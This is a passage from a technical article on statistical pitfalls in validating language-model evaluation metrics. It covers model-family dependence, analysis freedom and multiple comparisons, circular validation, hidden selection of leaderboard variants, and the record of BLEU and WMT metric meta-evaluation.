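They also argue that an older metric, AlphaHat, corrects for the paradox by multiplying each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. AlphaHat fell with accuracy in every subgroup of the second task. But in the first task, it had almost no relation to accuracy in five of the six subgroups, and its τ was +0.70 in the sixth. Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of the first task's networks were overtrained, which might explain the difference.

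### Ways to allow for families

The most direct remedy is to calculate a within-family correlation. A researcher subtracts each family's average metric score and average outcome from its members' values, then correlates the differences. For the invented families, this gives −1. With k families, Fisher's formula uses n − k − 2 in place of n − 3, so for thirty models in six families the term is 22 instead of 27. The method removes every influence that is constant within a family, including ones that nobody recorded. It does not remove the effect of scale, because models in the same family often differ mainly in size, and a model that is alone in its family contributes nothing to the correlation.

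To check whether a single family produces the result, the researcher can repeat the whole analysis without each family in turn and report how much the estimate moves. But this check cannot reveal a reversal that occurs in every family. Dropping any one of the three invented families leaves a pooled correlation of 0.69 or 0.91, so the metric would pass the check.

A bootstrap that resamples whole families gives a confidence interval for the pooled correlation. Desai and colleagues could do this with 31 families. Five families allow only 126 different resamples, and intervals from so few families tend to be too narrow. With the three invented families, one resample in nine would contain the same family three times.

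A researcher can use a permutation test within families to check whether the metric orders models in the same family better than chance. The researcher shuffles the outcome scores among the members of each family, recalculates the pooled correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the original. Shuffling doesn't change the family averages, so a difference between families cannot make the result significant. The invented data have 216 possible arrangements, and the original one gives the lowest pooled correlation, so the p-value is 1 even though that correlation is 0.87.

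Hierarchical models combine information from within and between families. They fit a line to all the evaluated models, with an offset for each family that is treated as a draw from a normal distribution. The slope can also vary between families. The regression should also include each family's average metric score as a predictor, because otherwise the slope mixes the trend within families with the trend between them. In the invented data, the rating falls by 0.5 points per metric point within families and rises by 0.83 between them.

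Linguists use hierarchical models to compare related languages. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), the usual version has two shortcomings: it ignores the structure inside each family, and it assumes that the members of every family are equally dependent. Families of language models also have this kind of structure, since two fine-tuned copies of one base model are more closely related than two generations of a product.

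The best-known solution comes from biology. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species are not independent data points and proposed comparing the differences between relatives. If traits change at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree, the difference between two sister species reflects only what happened after they separated, so it is independent of differences elsewhere in the tree. His method replaces each pair of sisters with an estimate of their ancestor and continues towards the root, which turns n species into n − 1 independent differences. The researcher scales these by branch length and correlates the differences in one trait with those in another. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes, 2022) recommends such methods to linguists because they keep all the data, whereas a balanced sample of languages discards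 most of it and still does not achieve independence.

To apply this to language models, a researcher needs the models' family tree, which developers often do not disclose. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers one from the models' outputs by comparing the words they produce in the same contexts, much as geneticists compare variants of a gene. It recovered the known families and subfamilies of open models. A tree is only an approximation, because developers also merge models and train them on the outputs of unrelated ones.

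### Multilingual metrics and the power of within-family tests

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested four metrics of how similarly a language model represents different languages. They measured the outcome, transfer, by training each of 21 base models further on English examples of five tasks and then testing its accuracy on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. The models came from five families, four with five models each and one with a single model.

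ILO measures how often the nearest neighbours of a word in the model's internal representation belong to other languages. ANC measures whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. GMM dominance is the share of words that fit another language's cluster better than their own. CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities between sentences. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with transfer and the p-value from permutation within families.

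| Metric | All models | Adjusted for size | p within families | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

Only ILO passed the permutation test within families. Holmström and colleagues recommend it for that reason and attribute ANC's correlation to differences between families. The last four columns do not fit that explanation well, because ANC ordered the models in three families almost as well as ILO did and failed badly in one, XGLM.

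ANC does better on another reasonable test, which averages the Spearman correlations within each family. If the order is random, a Spearman correlation over five models has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over four families has a standard deviation of 0.25. ANC's four correlations average 0.48, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The permutation test instead recalculates the pooled correlation, which gives more weight to families whose members lie far apart in the overall ranking. ILO's average is higher, at 0.70, so it remains the better-supported metric, but the data do not show that ANC fails within families.

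Null results like ANC's are generally weak evidence because tests within families have little power. Even with four families of five models each, a test reaches 80% power only if the true correlation within families is at least about 0.6.

Siblings also tend to have similar metric scores, which narrows the range of scores within each family. If the correlation between siblings' scores, ρₓ, is 0.7, only 30% of the metric's variance lies within families. If siblings' errors were independent, a metric with an overall correlation of 0.7 would then have a correlation of 0.47 within families, and a study of six families of five models would detect it only about two times in three. If the correlation between siblings' errors, ρₑ, were also 0.7, the spread of errors within families would shrink in proportion to the spread of scores, and the correlation would stay at 0.7. But siblings don't share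 measurement noise, so the true within-family correlation is probably between 0.47 and 0.7.

Model size could still explain ILO's success. Holmström and colleagues note that parameter count correlates with both sharing and transfer in most of the families. They adjusted for size across all the models and accounted for family in a separate test, but neither test controlled for both. A metric that only recorded each model's size might therefore also have passed the permutation test.

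### Translated benchmarks without each family in turn

MMLU is a widely used English benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked whether scores on machine-translated MMLU predict scores on tests written in the target language. They ran 29 models from 17 families on seven pairings of a translated and a native test, in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each pairing, they checked whether adding the translated score improved a prediction of the native score based on the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language.

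They then refitted all seven regressions, leaving out one family at a time, for 119 refits in total. In four pairings, the translated score remained a significant predictor in every refit. The strongest of these was with Sweden's university entrance and professional licensing exams, where the translated score explained an additional 12.8% of the variance in the native score. For a test of facts about Sweden, the translated score was not significant with the full panel or in any refit.

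The significance of the other two pairings depended on which families the panel included. For an Estonian exam set, the translated score lost significance without the Qwen models (p = 0.10). For the Danish citizenship test, it lost significance when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was removed, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.11. The Danish p-value was 0.027 with all 29 models, so a modest change was enough to push it past 0.05. Removing four models also reduces power. How much the slope changed in each refit would show a family's influence more clearly than whether the result stayed significant.

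Thellmann and colleagues resampled individual models for their confidence intervals, which treats siblings as independent. The resulting error is smaller than it would be in a panel of six large families, because their models average only about 1.3 siblings each. With both correlations at 0.7, the design effect is 1.64, so the 29 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. It is also unclear where one family ends and another begins. The count of 17 families appears to include Xwen-72B as a family of its own, although its developers built it from a Qwen model. If so, leaving out the Qwen family would still have left a close relative in the panel.

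### Why pairs of models do not enlarge the sample

Some studies compare pairs of models, which makes the sample look much larger than it is. Six models form fifteen pairs, but each model belongs to five of them, so one misjudged model can make five comparisons wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026) handled this dependence explicitly in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. To predict how often two models would choose the same wrong answer, they measured how dissimilar the models' answers to open-ended prompts were, using the fact that similar texts compress better together than apart. The 38 models formed 703 pairs, and each model appeared in 37 of them.

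Suppose the value for a pair of models i and j is μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where g is the effect of a single model and e is particular to the pair. Each model's effect has a weight of 2/M in the average over all pairs of M models, so the variance of that average is

4 × variance of g / M + variance of e / [M(M − 1)/2]

The second term shrinks quickly as models are added, but the first depends only on the number of models. Tieman and Markou found that the effects of individual models accounted for 59% of the variance in their metric's ranks and 61% to 85% of the variance in the outcome's ranks.

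For estimating a correlation, the 703 pairs carry roughly as much information as 70 to 95 independent pairs. This rough estimate comes from the overlap between pairs. Each pair shares a model with 72 others, and two pairs that share one model have half of the single-model effects in common. Their metric values therefore correlate at about 0.29 and their outcomes at 0.31 to 0.42, which gives a design effect between 7 and 10.

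Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models instead of pairs. For each resample, they drew 38 models with replacement, formed every pair of distinct models among them, and recalculated the correlation. In 300 simulations with no real association, the resulting 95% interval wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, slightly less than the expected 5%.

After adjustment for similarity of meaning and for accuracy, more dissimilar models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The average partial correlation was −0.22, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.12. That narrower interval comes from the variation between the ten benchmarks. Because the same 38 models were tested on all ten, it indicates how the result might change with other benchmarks but gives little information about other models.

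## Freedom in choosing the metric and the analysis

The intervals and tests for small panels, scale and families assume that the metric, the outcome and the formula are fixed. In practice, researchers choose them, often after looking at the scores. The table lists the choices open to a team that computes a metric from a language model's internal representations and wants to show that it predicts quality.

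| Choice | Options in this example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Metric variant | Ways of normalising the score | 4 |
| Layer or checkpoint | Layers at which to compute the metric | 6 |
| Subset of tasks | All, reasoning only, or English only | 3 |
| Averaging | Equal weight for each task or for each question | 2 |
| Coefficient | Pearson, Spearman or Kendall | 3 |
| Outcome | Accuracy after further training, or human ratings | 2 |
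| Exclusions | With or without an outlying model | 2 |

Together, these options produce 1,728 possible correlations, of which a paper may report only one. Each option is defensible, but the resulting correlations can differ greatly. Two programs for calculating BLEU gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.42 over the same 20 translation systems, and one safety correlation changes sign depending on the scoring rule.

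### Misleading results without intent

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how such freedom affects experiments that compare group averages. They generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, analysed each in several common ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table gives a similar choice in a validation study.

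| Freedom in the simulation | False positives | Similar choice in a validation study |
|---|---|---|
| Using either of two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Human ratings or benchmark accuracy |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 give no result | 7.7% | Adding newly released models |
| Adjusting for gender or not | 11.7% | Adjusting for model size or not |
| Dropping one of three conditions or not | 12.6% | Dropping a model family or not |
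| All four | 60.7% | |

The exact false-positive rates would differ for correlations over a few models, but they would still rise because each extra analysis is another chance of a lucky result. Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. Those who had heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who had heard another song (p = 0.040).

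This can happen even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures: a researcher may have only one possible test, choose one of several before seeing the data, run many and report the best, or run a single test whose details depend on the data. They think researchers usually do the last. Different data would then have suggested a different, equally well-justified analysis, which matters because a p-value describes what would happen across all the data sets that could have occurred. The researcher still feels that the analysis was chosen in advance, because they ran only one and had a good reason for it.

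In a validation study, a team might plot nine models, notice one far from the line, and find that its developer trained it in an unusual way. The team excludes it and calculates one correlation. If a different model had been far from the line, the team would probably have found something unusual about that one. Even an exclusion meant to reduce noise can depend on the sample in this way. In an example from Rubin (2017), a researcher drops a question from a questionnaire if it lowers internal consistency in the current sample, but might have kept it with another sample. Dropping a "noisy" task from a benchmark average is the same kind of decision.

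### The largest correlation expected by chance

A team that tries fifty useless metrics on nine models will typically find one that correlates with the outcome at about 0.7. If scores are normally distributed and a metric is unrelated to the outcome, the probability density of its correlation r across n models is proportional to (1 − r²) raised to the power (n − 4)/2. For nine models the power is 2.5, and r exceeds 0.72 with probability 0.014. If the metrics are independent, the probability that all fifty correlations stay below 0.72 is 0.986⁵⁰, or about one half.

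A simulation gives the same figure without the formula. It draws nine random outcomes and fifty sets of nine random metric scores, records the highest of the fifty correlations, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median of these maximums is 0.72, and nine in ten lie between 0.56 and 0.87. If the researcher also accepts strong negative correlations and explains the sign afterwards, the median absolute correlation rises to 0.78. With nine models, a correlation of 0.67 is statistically significant, so the best of fifty random metrics will usually have a significant p-value.

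The table gives the median of the highest correlation for other panels and searches.

| Models in panel | Best of 10 metrics | Best of 50 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Adding models lowers these values much faster than trying more metrics raises them. Searches of this size do occur on small sets of models. For example, one study of reward models tested many combinations of metric and category on nine models.

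Real metrics are seldom independent, which lowers the best correlation expected by chance. Suppose any two of the fifty metrics correlate at c across models. The chance error in each metric's correlation with the outcome is then roughly √c times a part that all fifty share, plus √(1 − c) times a part of its own. Picking the best metric raises the correlation only through the separate parts. When c is 0.5, the typical best correlation over nine models falls from 0.72 to about 0.57, about what 12 independent metrics would give. When c is 0.9, it falls to about 0.28, equivalent to fewer than three independent metrics.

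Correlated metrics create a different problem. If one of fifty near-identical metrics correlates strongly with the outcome by chance, most of the others will too. A paper that reports all fifty may then seem to have confirmed its result many times.

### Circular validation

Validation is circular when researchers choose or tune a metric on a set of models and then report its correlation on those same models. The classic exposure of this error is *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Many brain-imaging papers had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion, including one of 0.96 between anxiety-proneness and activity in one brain region. Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality measures at no more than about 0.8 and that of the imaging at about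 0.7. With those reliabilities, the highest correlation a study should expect to observe is about 0.74, even if the true correlation is perfect.

A brain scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had selected the voxels for their correlations, and 53 replied. For 28 of the papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality or emotion score, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these papers.

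Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels that had a positive correlation with p below 0.01 and averaged their activity. The averages correlated very highly with the behavioural scores, which were also random, and the scatter plots looked convincing. Averaging inflates the correlation further. If 50 voxels each correlate at 0.8 with the behaviour but are otherwise unrelated, their other variation cancels and the average correlates at about 0.99. Combining the best metrics from a search can likewise raise the correlation without improving prediction.

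Tuning the weights of a composite is also circular if the test uses the same models. With p useless metrics and n models, a regression explains p/(n − 1) of the variance in the outcome on average. Four useless metrics fitted to nine models therefore explain half the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.7, even without any search.

Machine-learning researchers now run searches nearly as wide as those in brain imaging. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* uses stepwise regression over 32 language models to select, for each of 89 benchmarks, words in ordinary text whose predictability to a model indicates its score. Among 10,000 independent predictors unrelated to a benchmark, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.62 with the scores of 32 models, and each further step of the regression would improve the fit. A good fit on those 32 models is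 therefore weak evidence, and testing whether the selected words predict the scores of other models would be more useful.

Vul and colleagues recommended using half of each person's scans to select voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. For language models, the equivalent would be to pick a metric on half the test questions and validate it on the rest. This removes errors peculiar to the questions, but a useless metric that correlates with quality by chance across the models will do so in both halves. To avoid that, a researcher must keep some models, preferably whole families, out of the search.

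### Whether two benchmarks agree

The choice of outcome, models and coefficient can determine a result even when there is only one metric. Developers of a new benchmark often defend it by showing that it ranks models similarly to an established one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models.

Several established benchmarks could usually serve as the outcome. AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows instructions, had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with the Chatbot Arena ranking but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure similar abilities. Chatbot Arena had a τ of 0.87 with MT-Bench but 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six benchmarks that Hugging Face ran for open models. Each figure came from 20 randomly drawn models, so some of the difference is sampling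 error.

The choice of models also affected agreement. When Perlitz and colleagues drew small random subsets of models, the standard deviation of τ between subsets approached 0.25. Agreement was lower among models of neighbouring rank than among models drawn from the whole range, as expected from range restriction.

Researchers have used thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 to declare agreement, and some have applied the same threshold to both Pearson's r and Kendall's τ. Across pairs of benchmarks, r was about 0.2 higher than τ. This gap comes from the coefficients' different scales rather than from the benchmarks. For normally distributed scores, τ equals (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.80 corresponds to a τ of 0.59. With the same data, a team can therefore pass a threshold of 0.7 using r and fail it using τ.

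Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark with an average of many established ones, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow ranges of quality. They also replace the fixed threshold for agreement with a relative one, under which a benchmark agrees with the average if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below what is typical for other benchmarks. Following their recommendations on the reference, the models and the coefficient reduced the standard deviation of results from 0.31 to 0.10.

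This makes results more consistent, which limits a team's room to pick a favourable one, but a consistent result can still be wrong. If benchmarks' correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks will pass the relative threshold, however low those correlations are. An average of many benchmarks also reflects model scale at least as strongly as any one of them. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that strong models are strong at many tasks and that high agreement does not show that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

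### Which correlation to calculate

Researchers who compare text metrics choose both a correlation coefficient and a way of grouping the scores. In their study of six datasets, Gao and colleagues combined four groupings with three coefficients into 12 correlation measures, and used each to rank 32 metrics. No two measures produced the same ranking on the dataset they examined first, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

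They then asked which measure separates metrics best and which gives the most stable ranking. For separation, they tested every pair of metrics for a difference in correlation and averaged the p-values, so a lower average means better separation. For stability, they split the test inputs in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and calculated the τ between the two rankings. The table shows results for six of the 12 measures, averaged over 30 subsets of the data.

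| Grouping | Coefficient | Average p-value | Stability (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | Pearson | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| All answers pooled | Kendall | 0.125 | 0.753 |
| Within each input, then averaged | Pearson | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| One average per model | Pearson | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| One average per model | Spearman | 0.339 | 0.485 |
| One average per model | Kendall | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Pearson's r over all the pooled answers is the best of the 12 measures. It is the most precise, but it measures something different from a model-level correlation. Pooling gives hundreds or thousands of data points instead of 5 to 16, and it favours metrics whose scores reflect how hard each input is, which doesn't help someone choose between models. The stability test also keeps the same models in both halves, so it does not show how a ranking of metrics would change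 with new models.

Model-level rank correlations gave poor results because 14 of the 30 subsets contained only five models. Five models form ten pairs, so without ties τ can take only 11 values, and many of the 32 metrics must have the same τ as another metric. A team with so few models can't distinguish good metrics from mediocre ones by rank, and switching to the pooled correlation hides the shortage of models but doesn't fix it.

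### Hidden selection of models

Developers have a similar freedom when they choose which model to submit to a leaderboard. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a site that ranks models by votes, and released the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much selection of this kind a published lead could withstand.

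In their model, a developer scores k variants, submits the one with the highest score, and leads a rival by a margin M. The scores are normal with a variance of 1. Two variants correlate at ρ_w, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and a variant correlates with the rival at ρ_b. The case that most favours a false claim is the one in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability of a margin above m is then

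P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))ᵏ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is the part of the margin that all the variants share, with a variance of 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Given G, the variants' remaining errors are independent, so the kth power is the probability that every variant stays below m. E averages this probability over the possible values of G. The same reasoning applies to fifty correlated metrics. When ρ_b is 0.5, 27 variants require as large a margin as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on ρ_w.

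Yang and Chen applied this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked one from another developer. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three leads exceeded the usual one-sided threshold of 1.64, before any correction for selection. A Bonferroni correction for 27 variants raises the threshold to about 2.90, and one claim passed it. No claim passed Yang and Chen's own correction, which assumes that any two variants correlate at 0.56 or more. That correction could not assess the claim that passed Bonferroni, because the two models were too similar for its assumptions to hold. On the leaderboard's second version, one claim among the top five, with a lead of 3.01 standard errors, passed every correction.

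The 391 failures are weak evidence about hidden selection, since these leads were too small to pass even for models submitted without it. They also don't show that the leaderboard is uninformative, because neighbours in a long ranking have the smallest gaps, and the same data could easily separate the first model from the hundredth. Selection mattered for the few larger leads. The claim to first place, at 2.61 standard errors, would hold after selection from 27 variants only if every pair of variants correlated at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after allowing for errors in the estimated inputs. Nobody outside the company can check these correlations.

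The correction itself depends on a choice of analysis. Among five versions of a small Qwen model, the correlation between scores was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but 0.46 when benchmarks were weighted equally, as on the leaderboard. Most of the random error in the equally weighted score came from GSM8K, which has only 1,319 mathematics problems and therefore gives a noisier average. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

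Hidden selection also affects validation studies that take their panel from a leaderboard. If a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants whose scores correlate at 0.56 and submits the one with the best score, that score will be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average. This selection does not inflate the submitted model's downstream outcome, so the metric will overrate models from developers that test many variants privately.

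### Remedies

**Fixing the analysis beforehand.** Preregistration means publishing a plan before seeing the data. In 2011 Simmons and colleagues asked mainly for disclosure. They wanted researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable, and report results with and without each exclusion and adjustment. *False-Positive Citations* (2018), by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, put particular weight on preregistering analyses. The plan has to settle every row of the table of choices. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) points out that stating only the hypothesis in advance gives no protection, since a researcher can still arrange the data to support it. Preregistering only "Our metric predicts human ratings" settles the outcome but leaves 864 of the 1,728 correlations to choose from.

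Preregistration is also harder to trust in machine learning than in a laboratory experiment. Benchmark scores for most well-known models are already public, so a team may have seen the pattern before writing its analysis plan.

**Testing on models released later.** A team can publish the exact metric and formula, then wait for new models. Their scores did not exist during the search, so the search cannot have inflated the correlation. This is the strongest remedy, but it has low statistical power when there are few new models. With nine, a metric whose true correlation is 0.7 would reach significance little more than half the time. A metric may also fail the test for other reasons, such as a narrower range of quality among recent models. New versions of models from the original panel are not fully independent of it. A team that cannot wait can leave out one model family at a time, provided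 it repeats the whole search without that family before predicting that family's scores.

In a specification curve, researchers run every defensible combination of metric and analysis choices and plot the resulting correlations in order of size. A reader can then see whether a correlation of 0.8 is typical or the highest of 1,728 results, and which choice changes it most. The results are not independent evidence, because every combination uses the same models. The researchers also decide which combinations count as reasonable, and a correlation can look robust because they varied trivial choices, such as how a score is smoothed, while holding the downstream outcome fixed.

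When a researcher searches fifty metrics for the best predictor, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.001, which over nine models means a correlation of at least 0.90. This is too strict if the metrics resemble each other. A permutation test avoids that problem if the researcher repeats the entire search after each shuffle of the outcomes and compares the original best correlation with the best from each shuffle. Shuffling only the outcomes keeps the metrics' scores intact, so the test accounts for correlations between metrics. However, the models must be exchangeable, so a panel with large model families needs a more restricted shuffle.

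Any such correction requires a complete count of what the team tried, including the analyses it abandoned. Where the count is unknown, a reader can use Yang and Chen's approach and calculate how many attempts would make the result non-significant. A correlation of 0.85 over nine models has a p-value of 0.0037, so it would remain significant after correction for 13 independent attempts but not for 14. The correction also requires a significance test, which many evaluations lack. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

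### Exploration

Many researchers would reply that applying these rules strictly would prevent discovery. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a network carries useful information, so a team that tested only its first guess would miss most good metrics. Gelman and Loken agree that it is entirely reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and say they often do so themselves. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) likewise treats open-ended exploration as worth studying apart from its effect on p-values.

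The reply is right and compatible with the criticism, which concerns how researchers describe the result. A paper can present a search as exploratory, state how many combinations the team tried, omit the p-value of the best combination, and specify which version to test on other models. Readers can then treat the metric as a promising candidate. If the paper instead presents the best combination as the only analysis, readers cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.72 came from one planned test or from a search over fifty useless metrics, the best of which would be expected to reach 0.72.

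## Metrics for translation, summaries, word vectors and bias after retesting

Researchers have retested text metrics for two decades. Some of the original claims failed, and others hold for a narrower set of systems or for coarser decisions than the metrics' users had in mind.

### BLEU and systems of another kind

BLEU's inventors validated it on five translators. Within four years, teams were tuning their systems to raise it, and papers routinely reported gains in BLEU without showing any translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

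The first half of the argument follows from the formula. For each n from one to four, let pₙ be the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than its reference, in which case it is e^(1 − reference length/translation length). One sentence from a 2005 contest had 18 words and punctuation marks. Fifteen of them matched a reference, as did 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences, so its score before the length penalty is 0.42.

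BLEU's formula does not constrain the order of the matching pieces. Cutting this sentence wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair leaves eight pieces, and shuffling them cannot lose a match. At least 8!, or 40,320, versions therefore score as well as the original, and most are gibberish. No real system shuffles words at random, so this shows only that such shuffling would not lower the BLEU score.

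Callison-Burch and colleagues also gave two practical cases. In the 2005 Arabic-to-English contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, the entry that people ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. R², the square of Pearson's r, was 0.14 between BLEU and human ratings of how much meaning each entry preserved. Without that entry, it was 0.87. The entry was only partly automatic, because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems that had learned from the same parallel text, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. Even the 0.87 is imprecise, since Fisher's formula puts the true r for six systems between 0.50 and 0.99.

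The second case was Systran, a rule-based system that translates with hand-written grammar and dictionaries. The researchers compared it with two statistical systems on French sentences from the European Parliament. One statistical system had learned from the full parliamentary corpus and the other from one sixty-fourth of it, a fraction the researchers chose because it gave a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges scored 300 sentences from each system and rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score implied.

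Three hand-picked systems can't give a useful correlation, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that BLEU can compare any two systems. The cause of the error is less certain. The statistical systems were trained on the same kind of text as the test sentences, so BLEU may have favoured parliamentary phrasing rather than penalised rule-based translation in general.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems built in similar ways. They also suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped because BLEU did not rise, such as adding grammatical structure to statistical systems.

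### The record over 284 correlations

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) searched one archive using a fixed procedure and collected every correlation he found between BLEU and human evaluation. He required each correlation to cover at least five systems or five texts, which left 284 correlations from 34 papers. He classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, using thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments and their surrogate endpoints.

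BLEU's correlations were mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole translation systems. They were poor for single translations and for programs that generate text from data, whether BLEU was used to score whole systems or individual texts. Reiter concluded that BLEU suits its original purpose of rejecting bad ideas during development, but advised against using it as a paper's main evidence that one method beats another.

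Reiter cites figures from the yearly translation contest now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which from 2007 to 2016 reported BLEU's correlation with human rankings on the same kind of news text. For German to English, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013, and for English to German from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. Reiter took this as a sign that BLEU's validity depends on details of the systems, the texts and the rating method, and so would be hard to predict in a new setting.

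Chance could produce much of this variation. If each contest had ten systems and the true correlation was 0.5, sample values would usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.86. But the German–English figures were never above 0.67 before 2013 and never below 0.83 from then on, and chance is a poor explanation for such a lasting shift. Mathur and colleagues suggest that strong rule-based systems, which tend to receive low BLEU scores, held the early correlations down. By 2016 few rule-based systems entered, and most of those did worse than statistical systems in human judgment. On this account, the correlations rose because the contest no longer included the systems that BLEU misjudged, not because BLEU had improved.

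Only one of the 34 papers Reiter reviewed compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the text, and it found only low or negative correlations. None of the papers measured the effect on real users. His review therefore supports the claim that BLEU roughly predicts how paid or volunteer raters judge translation systems, but not that it predicts how useful those systems are.

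### How the translation contest judges metrics now

The 2025 contest did not rank metrics by Pearson's r. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair. For whole systems they used soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems it takes the one-sided p-value for the first system being better, once from the human scores (p_h) and once from the metric (p_m), and averages

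1 − |p_h − p_m|

If people clearly prefer system X (p_h = 0.01), a metric that weakly favors X (p_m = 0.20) scores 0.81 for that pair, and one that clearly favors Y (p_m = 0.99) scores 0.02. If people can't tell which system is better (p_h = 0.5), the metric scores at least 0.5 whichever it favors. In 2025, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly identical scores, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 significantly different groups instead of 10.

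For single translations, the organisers took pairs of translations of the same source text and counted how often the metric ranked them as people did, including ties. Most metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so the organisers treated small differences as ties, using the cut-off that gave each metric its best result.

### Sentinel metrics

The restriction to translations of the same source responds to a flaw that Perrella and colleagues exposed in 2024 in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They built "sentinel" metrics that lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One sentinel takes only the source text as input. Another takes only the translation, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. If a sentinel ranks well, the test is rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations.

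The source-only sentinel can do well when a study pools all the answers, because a metric can then score well by predicting how hard each sentence is. The Pearson correlation that Gao and colleagues found most precise pools the answers in this way.

The table shows the 2025 results for both sentinels and several real metrics, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The third column leaves out translation systems that developers may have tuned to score higher on a metric.

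| Metric | All systems | Without tuned systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted to give a score | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi22 (COMET without a reference) | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
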